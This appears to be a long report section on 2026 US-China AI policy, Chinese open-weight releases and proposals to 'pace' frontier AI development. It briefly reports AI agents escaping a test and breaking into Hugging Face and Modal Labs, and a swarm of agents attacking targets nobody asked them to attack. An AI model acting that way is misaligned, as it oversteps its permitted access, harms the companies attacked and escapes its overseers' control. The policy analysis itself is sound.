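| Executive order on hosting | Allow hosting only by companies that guarantee security and accept liability for breaches | Dropped in 2025 |
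| Supply-chain rules | Use the Commerce Department's existing powers against Chinese open models | Drafted and dropped in 2025 |
| Ban on use by federal contractors | Remove Chinese models from government work | Proposed by Senator Tom Cotton in July 2026 |

Supporters of these limits had several motives. Cotton (2026) worried about hidden backdoors and American dependence on Chinese models, citing an estimate that nearly 80% of US startups build on them. He also wanted stricter chip controls and more American open models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected to theft. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that he said sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for companies that covertly distilled American models on an industrial scale, and that the White House still defended open weights in general.

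Sacks opposed restrictions on Chinese models as firmly as he opposed rules for American ones. Two days after warning that America could lose the race, he accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. A source close to the administration told Axios that those laboratories or their allies proposed banning open models every three to five months. Lawfare likewise pointed out that a strong free alternative badly hurts the closed laboratories' business.

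Companies that used the models objected too. Besides the large firms that signed the July open letter, an association of nearly 200 smaller ones wrote to the White House. *No Barriers Can Stop Open-source AI Tide*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Chinese open models made up more than 30% of American companies' usage on the service between February and July, and 46% in the peak week. The share across all American businesses is likely to be lower, because OpenRouter users are probably more willing than most to try different models.

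An outright ban could also have been nearly impossible to enforce because the weights can be downloaded, as Uko (2026) noted in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. Companies that want government contracts would have obeyed it, but criminals and people in other countries would not.

In August the administration settled on a framework that let companies voluntarily submit closed models for review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the text includes an explicit statement that it should not be read as limiting open models after their release. One person familiar with the discussions said that the framework depends on companies wanting the government's favour, and that "China doesn't care about that". Policy on Chinese models remained unsettled. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought the administration feared a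 closed American oligopoly more than it feared Chinese competition.

None of these proposals would have slowed AI development in China much, except perhaps by taking customers away from Chinese companies. They matter here because they show that the United States could have bound its own open developers in August 2026 and chose not to. The claim that "no authority can bind them" was therefore wrong about the American developers.

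Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposed that any model, American or Chinese, open or closed, should have to pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before it could be sold in the United States. This would give Chinese developers who want American customers a reason to test their models before publishing them. Others could still publish in China, and the weights would spread from there.

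### Three claims about China

People who cite Chinese models against a pause tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

China is close behind the United States in AI by most measures. DW described its lag as having shrunk from as much as five years to a few months, and the best estimates for open models in 2026 support the latter figure. The United States therefore can't stop for long by itself without losing its lead. Stefan Bauschard, a critic of the race argument, grants that it can't simply stop while China continues.

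Evidence on whether China would agree to slow AI development has to come from what its government says and does. Being close behind the United States doesn't show that China would refuse. The small gap could even make an agreement easier, since a country that is far behind has more to lose from a freeze at current levels.

Open releases would make an agreement to pause pointless only if people outside it could use published weights to keep pushing the frontier forward, and mostly they can't. Fine-tuning improves a published model, but building a much stronger one still takes a large training run, which few organisations can afford.

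Amodei said in the ChinaTalk interview that nearly everything he had written about R1 would have been the same if DeepSeek had kept the weights private and only sold access. He was worried that a Chinese company could build a strong model, and he considered whether the weights were public mostly "a red herring".

Openness seems to add little to the argument that a rival won't stop. Sacks could have written the same post if Moonshot had kept K3 closed. A secret Chinese model would arguably be a worse problem for a pause, because American officials can test a published one without asking Beijing, which gives them a fair idea of how far Chinese developers have got. Openness does matter a great deal to the argument about misuse, because publishing K3 gave it to everyone and not just to China.

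### Could Beijing stop its laboratories from publishing?

In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) has no doubt that the Chinese government can stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by law or otherwise. He infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

There were signs in 2026 that the Chinese authorities were preparing to use this power. In July, Quartz (2026) reported that they were discussing curbs on foreign access to the most capable Chinese models. On 16 October the Commerce Ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public through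 open-source releases or papers, and gives open-source exports a simplified licence.

If the draft becomes law in this form, a company that wants to publish weights using a listed technology will apparently need a simplified licence, which Beijing could later make harder to get without creating a new system. The exemption for what is already public reflects the fact that nobody can recall released weights. So far the draft has not stopped releases. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days later.

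A rule like this would be easier to enforce on companies than on individuals. An employee could leak a model, as someone leaked LLaMA, and Chinese researchers could move abroad. But training a model with trillions of parameters requires a company's data centre, and the government knows where those companies are.

### Would it want to?

Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after the K3 announcement, is the most quoted evidence that Beijing won't restrict open models. Xi called for encouraging "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster points out that this was the first of four views, and that in the second Xi called for stronger awareness of risk and for AI to stay secure and controllable. Xi also wanted better measures against loss of control. Webster thinks the government hasn't decided how to balance these aims. The phrase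 about openness dates from a 2017 national plan, written before modern language models existed, so it is weak evidence of a decision about their weights.

The Chinese government has reason to favor open releases because they put Chinese technology into products around the world, bring customers to Chinese cloud services, undercut expensive American models and help Chinese diplomacy. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at the Shanghai conference. Open releases also suit companies short of chips, because other people then run the models on their own hardware.

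American threats gave Beijing another reason not to stop. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations of theft a double standard and "AI hegemony", according to Caixin Global. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, an article by Zhang (2026) in the state-run Global Times, quoted experts who said that restrictions would expose American weakness without halting Chinese progress. Science and Technology Daily said Washington should instead regulate American closed models, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The ministry and state media were defending Chinese companies, so their statements are better evidence of the official line than of officials' private fears.

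Webster doubts that the Communist Party will turn against open models because dissidents could use them, as many Western observers expect. The government already monitors the platforms on which dissidents would have to organise, developers train some political discipline into their models, and the strongest models can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. He thinks officials are more likely to act when a model threatens Chinese computer systems. When he wrote this in August, American and British testers had rated Chinese models well behind on hacking. Soon afterwards, Z.AI published GLM-5.3, which can build working attacks on a web browser. If Beijing has a threshold for cyber risk, it is evidently higher than the risk posed by GLM-5.3.

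Official concern about larger dangers became more explicit in November, when Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The essay is not policy, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese leaders regard such fears as an American trick or a purely foreign concern.

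The companies may also stop releasing open weights for commercial reasons. Amodei told ChinaTalk that businesses that start with open weights often give them up when they need to make a profit. According to Caixin Global, Moonshot had $300 million in annual recurring revenue in June and was reportedly considering a Hong Kong stock market listing and a valuation above $30 billion. Investors who buy in at that valuation may question why the company gives away its main product.

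A ban on publishing Chinese models would deal with their misuse by outsiders but would not slow China's AI development. Beijing could keep every new model closed for security reasons while telling its companies to train faster, which is quite likely if it comes to see AI mainly as a weapon. People who want a pause need Beijing to limit training, and there is much less evidence that it is interested in doing so.

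### When an agreement would be worth keeping

The usual reply to the race argument is that a deal needs few participants. In February 2025 Amodei counted three to five companies in the United States that could make models at or near the frontier, and one in China. The number in China has grown since then but is still small, and the two governments have authority over nearly all of these companies. Developers elsewhere, such as Mistral in France and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, have been further from the frontier and buy the same scarce chips.

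Whether the two governments would keep a deal depends on what each thinks it would gain by cheating. Suppose, on an invented scale, that each government values both stopping at 10, racing while the other stops at 6, both racing at 2, and stopping while the other races at 0. Racing alone is worth less than a joint halt because the government fears losing control of what it builds. If it believes the other side will stop with probability p, then stopping is worth 10p and racing is worth 6p + 2(1 − p) = 4p + 2. Stopping is better when 10p > 4p + 2, which is when p is above one third.

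Small changes to these values matter a lot.

| Change to the example | Confidence needed that the other side will stop |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Outsiders keep advancing, so a joint halt is worth 7 | 67% |
| Falling behind is a disaster, worth −10 | 75% |
| Racing alone is worth 12 | No level is enough |

Sacks assumes the situation in the last row, where each side would rather win the race than stop together, so neither will keep a promise to stop. If each would rather stop together, the problem is trust, and inspections can help with that. Open weights belong in the second row. Developers outside the agreement make a joint halt less valuable, so each government needs more confidence in the other. The halt becomes pointless only if those developers could advance so fast that it was worth no more than racing alone.

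In 2025, Amodei called relations between the United States and China a "Hobbesian international anarchy" and expected them to race by default, but he thought really convincing evidence that AI endangered civilisation might change that. Such evidence would lower the value of winning. He didn't think it existed then, and said that people who wanted a pause should make finding it their "number one task".

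*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) questions the value of winning the AI race. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because a Chinese lead would let China dominate them militarily. Bauschard asks which abilities China would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, since building drones also takes factories, minerals and energy. He finds it odd that Amodei fears AI escaping human control but assumes it would obey Beijing. He also cites a warning that China might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it thought America was about to gain a decisive advantage.

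This last point is the most serious because it counts against the plan of getting far ahead and then slowing down safely. Beijing would have trouble telling whether Washington meant to use a large lead for safety or for weapons. Bauschard is weaker on what to do instead. A lead can be valuable even if no one is sure how valuable, and few governments would risk their security by assuming it is worth little.

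### From the May summit to Shenzhen

When Amodei gave the ChinaTalk interview, his understanding was that Chinese officials had shown little interest in earlier American attempts to discuss AI safety. By 2026 Beijing was at least as forthcoming about such talks as Washington. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that after Trump and Xi met in May, the Chinese government announced that the two countries would hold an AI dialogue, while the US government at first made no similar announcement.

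Chinese and US teams discussed AI and trade in September, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. Xi then visited Washington, and the governments announced that they would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting in November, and set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, and the Chinese one calls it AI throughout.

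Some people compared the U.S.-China dialogue on AI to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. China's government described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026), which doesn't suggest that it saw the dialogue as a step towards stopping AI development.

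On 11 November Bessent said he hoped to use the coming meetings in Shenzhen to build the channel for reporting risks and to compare standards for testing large models, according to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a report from the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi met there on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had talked about superintelligence without going into a definition.

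The September commitments don't limit what either country may train or publish, and they don't provide for inspections. They would help little against a dangerous open release, because people would have copied the weights by the time one government called the other. A warning could still give defenders a few days. Common testing standards look more promising, since two governments that measure danger in the same way could later agree on a level above which neither lets its companies publish or train models, though that would be a much bigger step than any they have taken.

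The new American rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. Washington is trying both to hold Chinese developers back and to reach an understanding with their government, and each effort can damage the other. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times expect more restrictions to push Chinese companies towards making everything they need at home. Amodei thought China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, which he considered too late to matter. If it catches up sooner, America will lose its only way of slowing Chinese developers without Beijing's agreement.

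## How the call for a pause became a call for pacing

In July 2026, while Washington was deciding how to hold Chinese developers back, more than a thousand people at the leading American companies signed a letter asking for a way to slow their own companies down. In September, the heads of several companies publicly agreed. Most of those chief executives had not signed the 2023 pause letter. They now asked for "pacing", and most of their proposals barely address developers who publish their weights.

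### Pacing and pausing

A pause stops developers from training models above a stated level. Pacing lets training continue but limits how quickly the best models improve. Some people who call for pacing want developers to slow down now. Others only want governments to prepare the inspections, laws and agreements they would need to slow development later, and may think the present speed is fine.

A year at half speed delays the frontier as much as a six-month stop, but companies still get new models to sell and safety researchers get stronger models to study. Pacing is probably harder to check, though, since an inspector can more easily tell whether a large training run is happening than whether research is going at half its usual speed.

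### "Pacing the Frontier"

The letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out on 28 July 2026, the day after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. Mowshowitz reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories warn that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They write that society may need more time, but that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research, but they don't yet ask anyone to slow down.

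*Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the first day's list that akrolsmir (2026) posted on GitHub, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that the total passed 1,200 within about a day and reached 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to start Safe Superintelligence. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The letter is therefore better evidence of what many senior researchers think than of what a typical employee thinks.

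Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta employed 1,116 of the letter's first 1,134 signatories, so at most 18 could have come from the Chinese companies that publish most of the strongest open models. The letter doesn't mention open weights. A developer three months behind the leaders isn't at the frontier, so tools that paced only the frontier would let it catch up, as the pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have.

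In endorsing the letter, OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government "alongside other labs and the open-source community". It had signed the July open-weights letter only days earlier, and the two positions are compatible. But OpenAI didn't say whether the open-source community would have to obey the limits it helped to design. Somebody would have to restrict open models at the frontier if the limits applied to open developers. Otherwise, those developers could overtake the companies that obeyed.

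The signatories also disagreed about what they might eventually want. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Vie McCoy, also of OpenAI, was "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight any permanent pause. Mowshowitz thinks the letter got so many signatures partly because its drafters chose the word "pacing" over "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown", and asked only for preparation. The signatures therefore don't show how many people would support an actual slowdown.

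### Positions then and now

| | Earlier position | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Thought a pause made little sense in 2023 | Signed the letter in July, proposed slowing down in September, still opposed stopping in November |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Told the Senate in May 2023 that he supported a new AI agency | Spoke in July of the "need" to slow development |
| Elon Musk | Signed the 2023 pause letter, then founded an AI company | Welcomed Amodei's plan in September |
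| Dean Ball, OpenAI | Helped write the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, which encouraged open weights | Signed the letter so that a plan exists if anyone needs it |
| Future of Life Institute | Asked in March 2023 for a six-month pause above GPT-4 | Has called since October 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence |
| Nate Soares, MIRI | MIRI wanted governments to halt superhuman AI | Still wanted an option to stop, but called the letter progress |
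| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Argued in 2024 that open models make the world safer | Attacked his rivals' talk of "doom" in July |

Looking back in September 2026, Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have done much with the extra time. The models of the day couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of serious deception or cyberattacks. He thought trying to solve their alignment problems was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models behave in ways worth studying, and he now thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

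Amodei also made a separate argument, that a pause was infeasible. In his January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, he rejected even a substantial slowdown because authoritarian countries would carry on. By September he wanted to slow down, but he had not accepted the case for stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), dated November, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. So he evidently thinks one company can stop, and presumably considers it infeasible to get everyone else to stop.

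The Future of Life Institute moved towards a longer but narrower ban. Its 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatures. The best open models long ago passed GPT-4, the limit in the earlier proposal, but none is superintelligent, so their developers could keep releasing models under the new proposal until they got much closer to superintelligence.

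Soares reviewed the letter clause by clause. He called it "decent by the standards of 2024", described "pace" as a weasel word, and wanted the letter to name the option of stopping before automated research accelerates out of control. The companies have moved towards MIRI, whose position has hardly changed. Ball's statement is narrower than either. He doesn't know whether or when anyone will need to slow AI development, but thinks it would be negligent not to have a plan to do so.

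Some of the most powerful people in the industry did not change their position. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reports that Zuckerberg criticised rival laboratories on the day his chief scientist signed the letter, and called tight control of AI "abandoning our values". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's AI company, however, agreed with Amodei within a day of his September essay, according to Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI* (2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang had spoken against slowing down two days earlier. President Trump posted repeatedly that week about winning, and Leavy considered those posts the right answer to Amodei.

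### What changed their minds

The letter came out a day after Kimi K3's weights, but the dates suggest that it was not a reaction to K3. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces the movement to three disclosures, all about closed models. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. On 4 June, six weeks before Moonshot announced K3, Anthropic said Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and became the first leading laboratory to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs.

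In his September essay, Amodei names two things that convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with similar motives and greater abilities could take over a large share of the internet's computers, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Altman said the incident was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Neither man's reasons involved open releases.

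Faster automated research also makes extra time more useful. Mowshowitz quotes one person who used to think slowing down was pointless, since a year's pause at GPT-2 would have changed nothing. After seeing how much AI agents sped up the best alignment researchers, the person now thinks six more months could decide the outcome. Someone who expects slower progress has much less reason to agree. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz attributes many disagreements over pacing to different expectations about how fast AI will improve by default.

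Open releases had more influence on what the proposals ask for. Axios lists Chinese open-weight models among the main obstacles to a slowdown, because a laboratory or country that slows alone may lose its lead. This risk is a good reason to ask for an international effort, as the letter does, and for the chip controls Anthropic wants. Open releases may also have made people more worried about misuse. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, which can build working cyberattacks, a month before Amodei's September essay. But the leaders' two main reasons for slowing down would have been the same if every Chinese developer had kept its weights private.

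### Anthropic's statement on open weights

After critics accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weight models, the company published a statement by Amodei the day before the pacing letter. He said Anthropic had never advocated such a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than America's and use them for military dominance or repression. He thinks this danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are public. The most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army. His lesser fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. He accepts that open weights may add to these risks. But forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not help, because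 the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei proposed three measures instead: keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, crack down on industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models before release. The tests would cover open and closed models from any country and check for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models from startups and universities would be exempt. He also mentioned research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training, which might make open models safer.

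Of the three measures, only the tests could keep a particular dangerous model from the public. Amodei acknowledges that they would have to be global to work, so the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree to them. He thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, because a pandemic would hurt China too. Until it does, a Chinese company could still publish the weights of a model that failed an American test, and criminals could use them. Amodei finds the same weakness in a ban.

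These measures do little to limit the pace of American development, because a company that passes its tests can train and release models as quickly as it likes. Amodei's September essay went further.

### Evaluators and waiting periods

*We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have, so the evaluators can check its finished models and how it trains them. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in that order. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators this access.

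The plan covers Chinese open developers only in its last step. Developers behind the frontier, in any country, might also not count as frontier companies. An evaluator based at a company can watch how it trains a model and uses it internally, but nobody can watch what other people do with the copies they download.

The "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for is longer than most estimates of the American lead. If the lead is six months and Chinese developers keep their full speed, American companies alone can delay the frontier by at most six months. A delay of one year would require half of the Chinese developers' progress to depend on the American companies, and a delay of two years would require three quarters. Nobody knows whether the dependence is that strong. If it isn't, the plan needs its third step, which Amodei considers one of the harder parts.

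In November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit is the most specific. For the first 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, a company couldn't use it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait. This would give people time to study each generation of AI before companies used it to help build the next.

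Such a wait only makes sense for a model whose developer controls who uses it. If a company published the weights of a new frontier model on the first day, any other laboratory could start using it for research. A law requiring the wait would therefore also have to delay publication of the weights, at least for frontier models. The law would not delay models published abroad, and an American laboratory under the speed limit might be tempted to use one for its research while it waited to use its own.

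### A limit on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits on how capable a model developers may train. Developers would promise not to exceed them until they reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. For a text of N tokens, perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to the i-th token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8.

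A promise to stop at a given level until some condition is met is a pause by most definitions, although Pachocki presents it as a form of pacing. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea but prefer other proposals. They warn that developers could game the perplexity measure. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly.

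Pachocki concedes that perplexity misses advances made after pre-training. This would matter a great deal for open developers, because even if Kimi K3 had been exactly at the limit, Moonshot could have used reinforcement learning to turn it into K3.1 Pro without exceeding that level. Distillation would also remain possible, and the limit would bind only developers who had promised to respect it.

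### AI 2040: Plan A

The most complete plan, *AI 2040*, comes from outside the companies. Published by AI Futures Project in July 2026, it is a scenario in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains how the scenario's joint regime between the United States and China would work.

1. The two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or manufacture.
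2. They find the existing chips, using customer records and the size and power consumption of data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of them.
3. They move those chips to registered data centres, where each government can inspect what the other is doing.
4. They set a ceiling on what AI may be able to do and raise it together. Companies go on training and selling models below the ceiling.

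Plan A combines pacing with a pause. In the mid-2030s, the two countries stop advancing AI once it is about as capable as the best human experts, and use it to work on alignment for several years.

Under Plan A, all AI research would be public so that dozens of companies around the world could catch up with the frontier. Opponents of a pause warn that others will catch up while the leaders wait, but under the plan this is harmless as long as nobody can go above the ceiling.

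Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights". The plan would ban further advanced open-weight models, although one author has since written that it could still work without the ban. People who value privacy object strongly, because if everyone must use AI in monitored data centres, governments could read almost everything they do with it. Running an open model on one's own machine avoids that. This is a good argument for open weights, and most pacing proposals do not address it.

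Plan A covers more of the problem than Amodei's essays, but it can't recall the weights already in circulation, and it leaves about 1.5% of chips unaccounted for. *Introducing Plan A* says that a country secretly using those chips would need more than a decade to reach runaway self-improvement. The chips could still be used to do a lot of lesser damage much sooner. If the world had, for example, 20 million chips like Nvidia's H100, 1.5% would be 300,000. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, in about two days they could do as much computation as Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training took.

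The plan also has a time limit, and its supporters accept that it has to achieve its purpose within a few decades. If better chips and methods eventually let people train dangerous AI on the sort of hardware a university owns, inspections will no longer be enough, because anyone could hide a few machines. Publishing all research could make this happen sooner, though it would also reduce companies' incentive to race for secret discoveries.

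### The six-week delay

Alongside the November essay, Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and promised as an experiment to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research (Parekh 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). Its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors don't seem to have expected either measure to cost much.

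Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods during the delay and then use them in the run that starts in January.

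| Measure | Median delay to fully automated AI research | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These forecasts are very uncertain. They assume that the waits apply the whole time AI is speeding up its own development, and the estimate for the longer wait also assumes that this wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Even so, they suggest that a rule about how companies use their models could do far more than delaying the start of one training run.

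People who want a pause thought the plan did too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) had compared Amodei's September plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, when the driver needed to stop. After reading the November essay, he wrote that he should have said 85 instead of 50. If, as he supposes, six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a dangerous level of ability, a 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days.

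Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time is needed. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and says relatively little about agreements with other countries. Lifland expects safe superintelligence to take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably unavoidable. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China.

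### "They could just stop"

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, made the simplest objection to the pacing letter: "It is their company. They could just stop" (quoted in The Next Web). Katja Grace had made a similar point in April in *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026). She noted that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all said AI posed a huge risk, and asked why four such powerful people couldn't arrange something among themselves.

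Sinofsky is right that a company can stop. According to Axios, Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The government can also stop a company. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that export controls took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks in the summer. The controls worked because Anthropic held the only copies. If it had published the weights, an order to withdraw them would have achieved very little.

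A company that stops alone may lose customers and staff to rivals that don't, and may barely slow the frontier. An agreement among several companies would work better, but agreeing to hold back products may break competition law. That legal risk is why one OpenAI signatory raised antitrust problems and why Amodei wants government support. It is a better reply to Grace than to Sinofsky, since no competition law requires a company to keep training models.

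In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) suggests a less risky version. One leading company would stop its capabilities research, move those staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed. In a one-month trial, the company would lose at most a month of its lead. The trial could well influence American rivals whose leaders already say they want to slow down. It would be much less likely to persuade Moonshot, which would gain from the month either way. A pause by one company therefore tests whether the leaders mean what they say, but it can't show whether open developers would cooperate.

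### Who would do the pacing

Critics also suspect the leaders of protecting their own position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which would help write rules it already follows. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose huge fines. Evaluators without that backing would depend on the company for access, and many would hope for a far better-paid job there. He thinks they would end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

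Amodei's November essay answers part of this objection. It proposes making the evaluators compulsory and letting the government block dangerous models before release or during training. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause. A company that mainly wanted to escape regulation would be unlikely to ask for either. But expensive rules can favour the companies best able to afford them, and an open developer that earns nothing from each download may find them especially hard to pay for.

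In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026), a software engineer, asks for a law that any model a company offers to the public must have open weights, which would remove the leaders' advantage. Models for internal use would be exempt. He believes this would slow the race, presumably because companies would have less to gain from spending billions on a model that everyone could copy. The law might do that, and it would make the market fairer. But it would also make the dangers that worry Amodei harder to control. Open developers would get every new public capability on the day of release, with no way to withdraw it, and companies could still use their strongest models in private, where automated research takes place.

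### What rivals would gain

The Next Web reported that, after the July letter, the economist Christian Catalini asked why China should hold back if American laboratories did. The letter's request for an international effort implies that a lasting slowdown would require China to take part. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts favour something like nuclear arms control, with verification and limits on both sides.

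How much rivals gain from Anthropic's six-week delay depends on how much it slowed the company's progress. On 3 December the best open model was 93 days behind the leaders. If the delay had stopped all progress, Anthropic would have given up 42 of those days, or 45% of the lead. If the true effect is 2 to 3 days, it has given up about 3%. For this delay, the forecast supports people who say that Anthropic has barely slowed down over those who say that it is handing the race to China.

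The proposed law is more serious. Its wait of 60 to 90 days would delay fully automated research by about two months, and AI that can do most office work by 3.5 to 5 months. If only American companies had to wait and Chinese companies kept working at full speed, that could eliminate the entire American lead. Amodei would respond by slowing China in other ways, mainly through tighter chip controls, and he supports three bills in Congress for that purpose. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That is true for a 14-day wait, but it is true for a 90-day wait only if chip controls or dependence on American models also slow Chinese developers, or if Beijing agrees to a similar rule.
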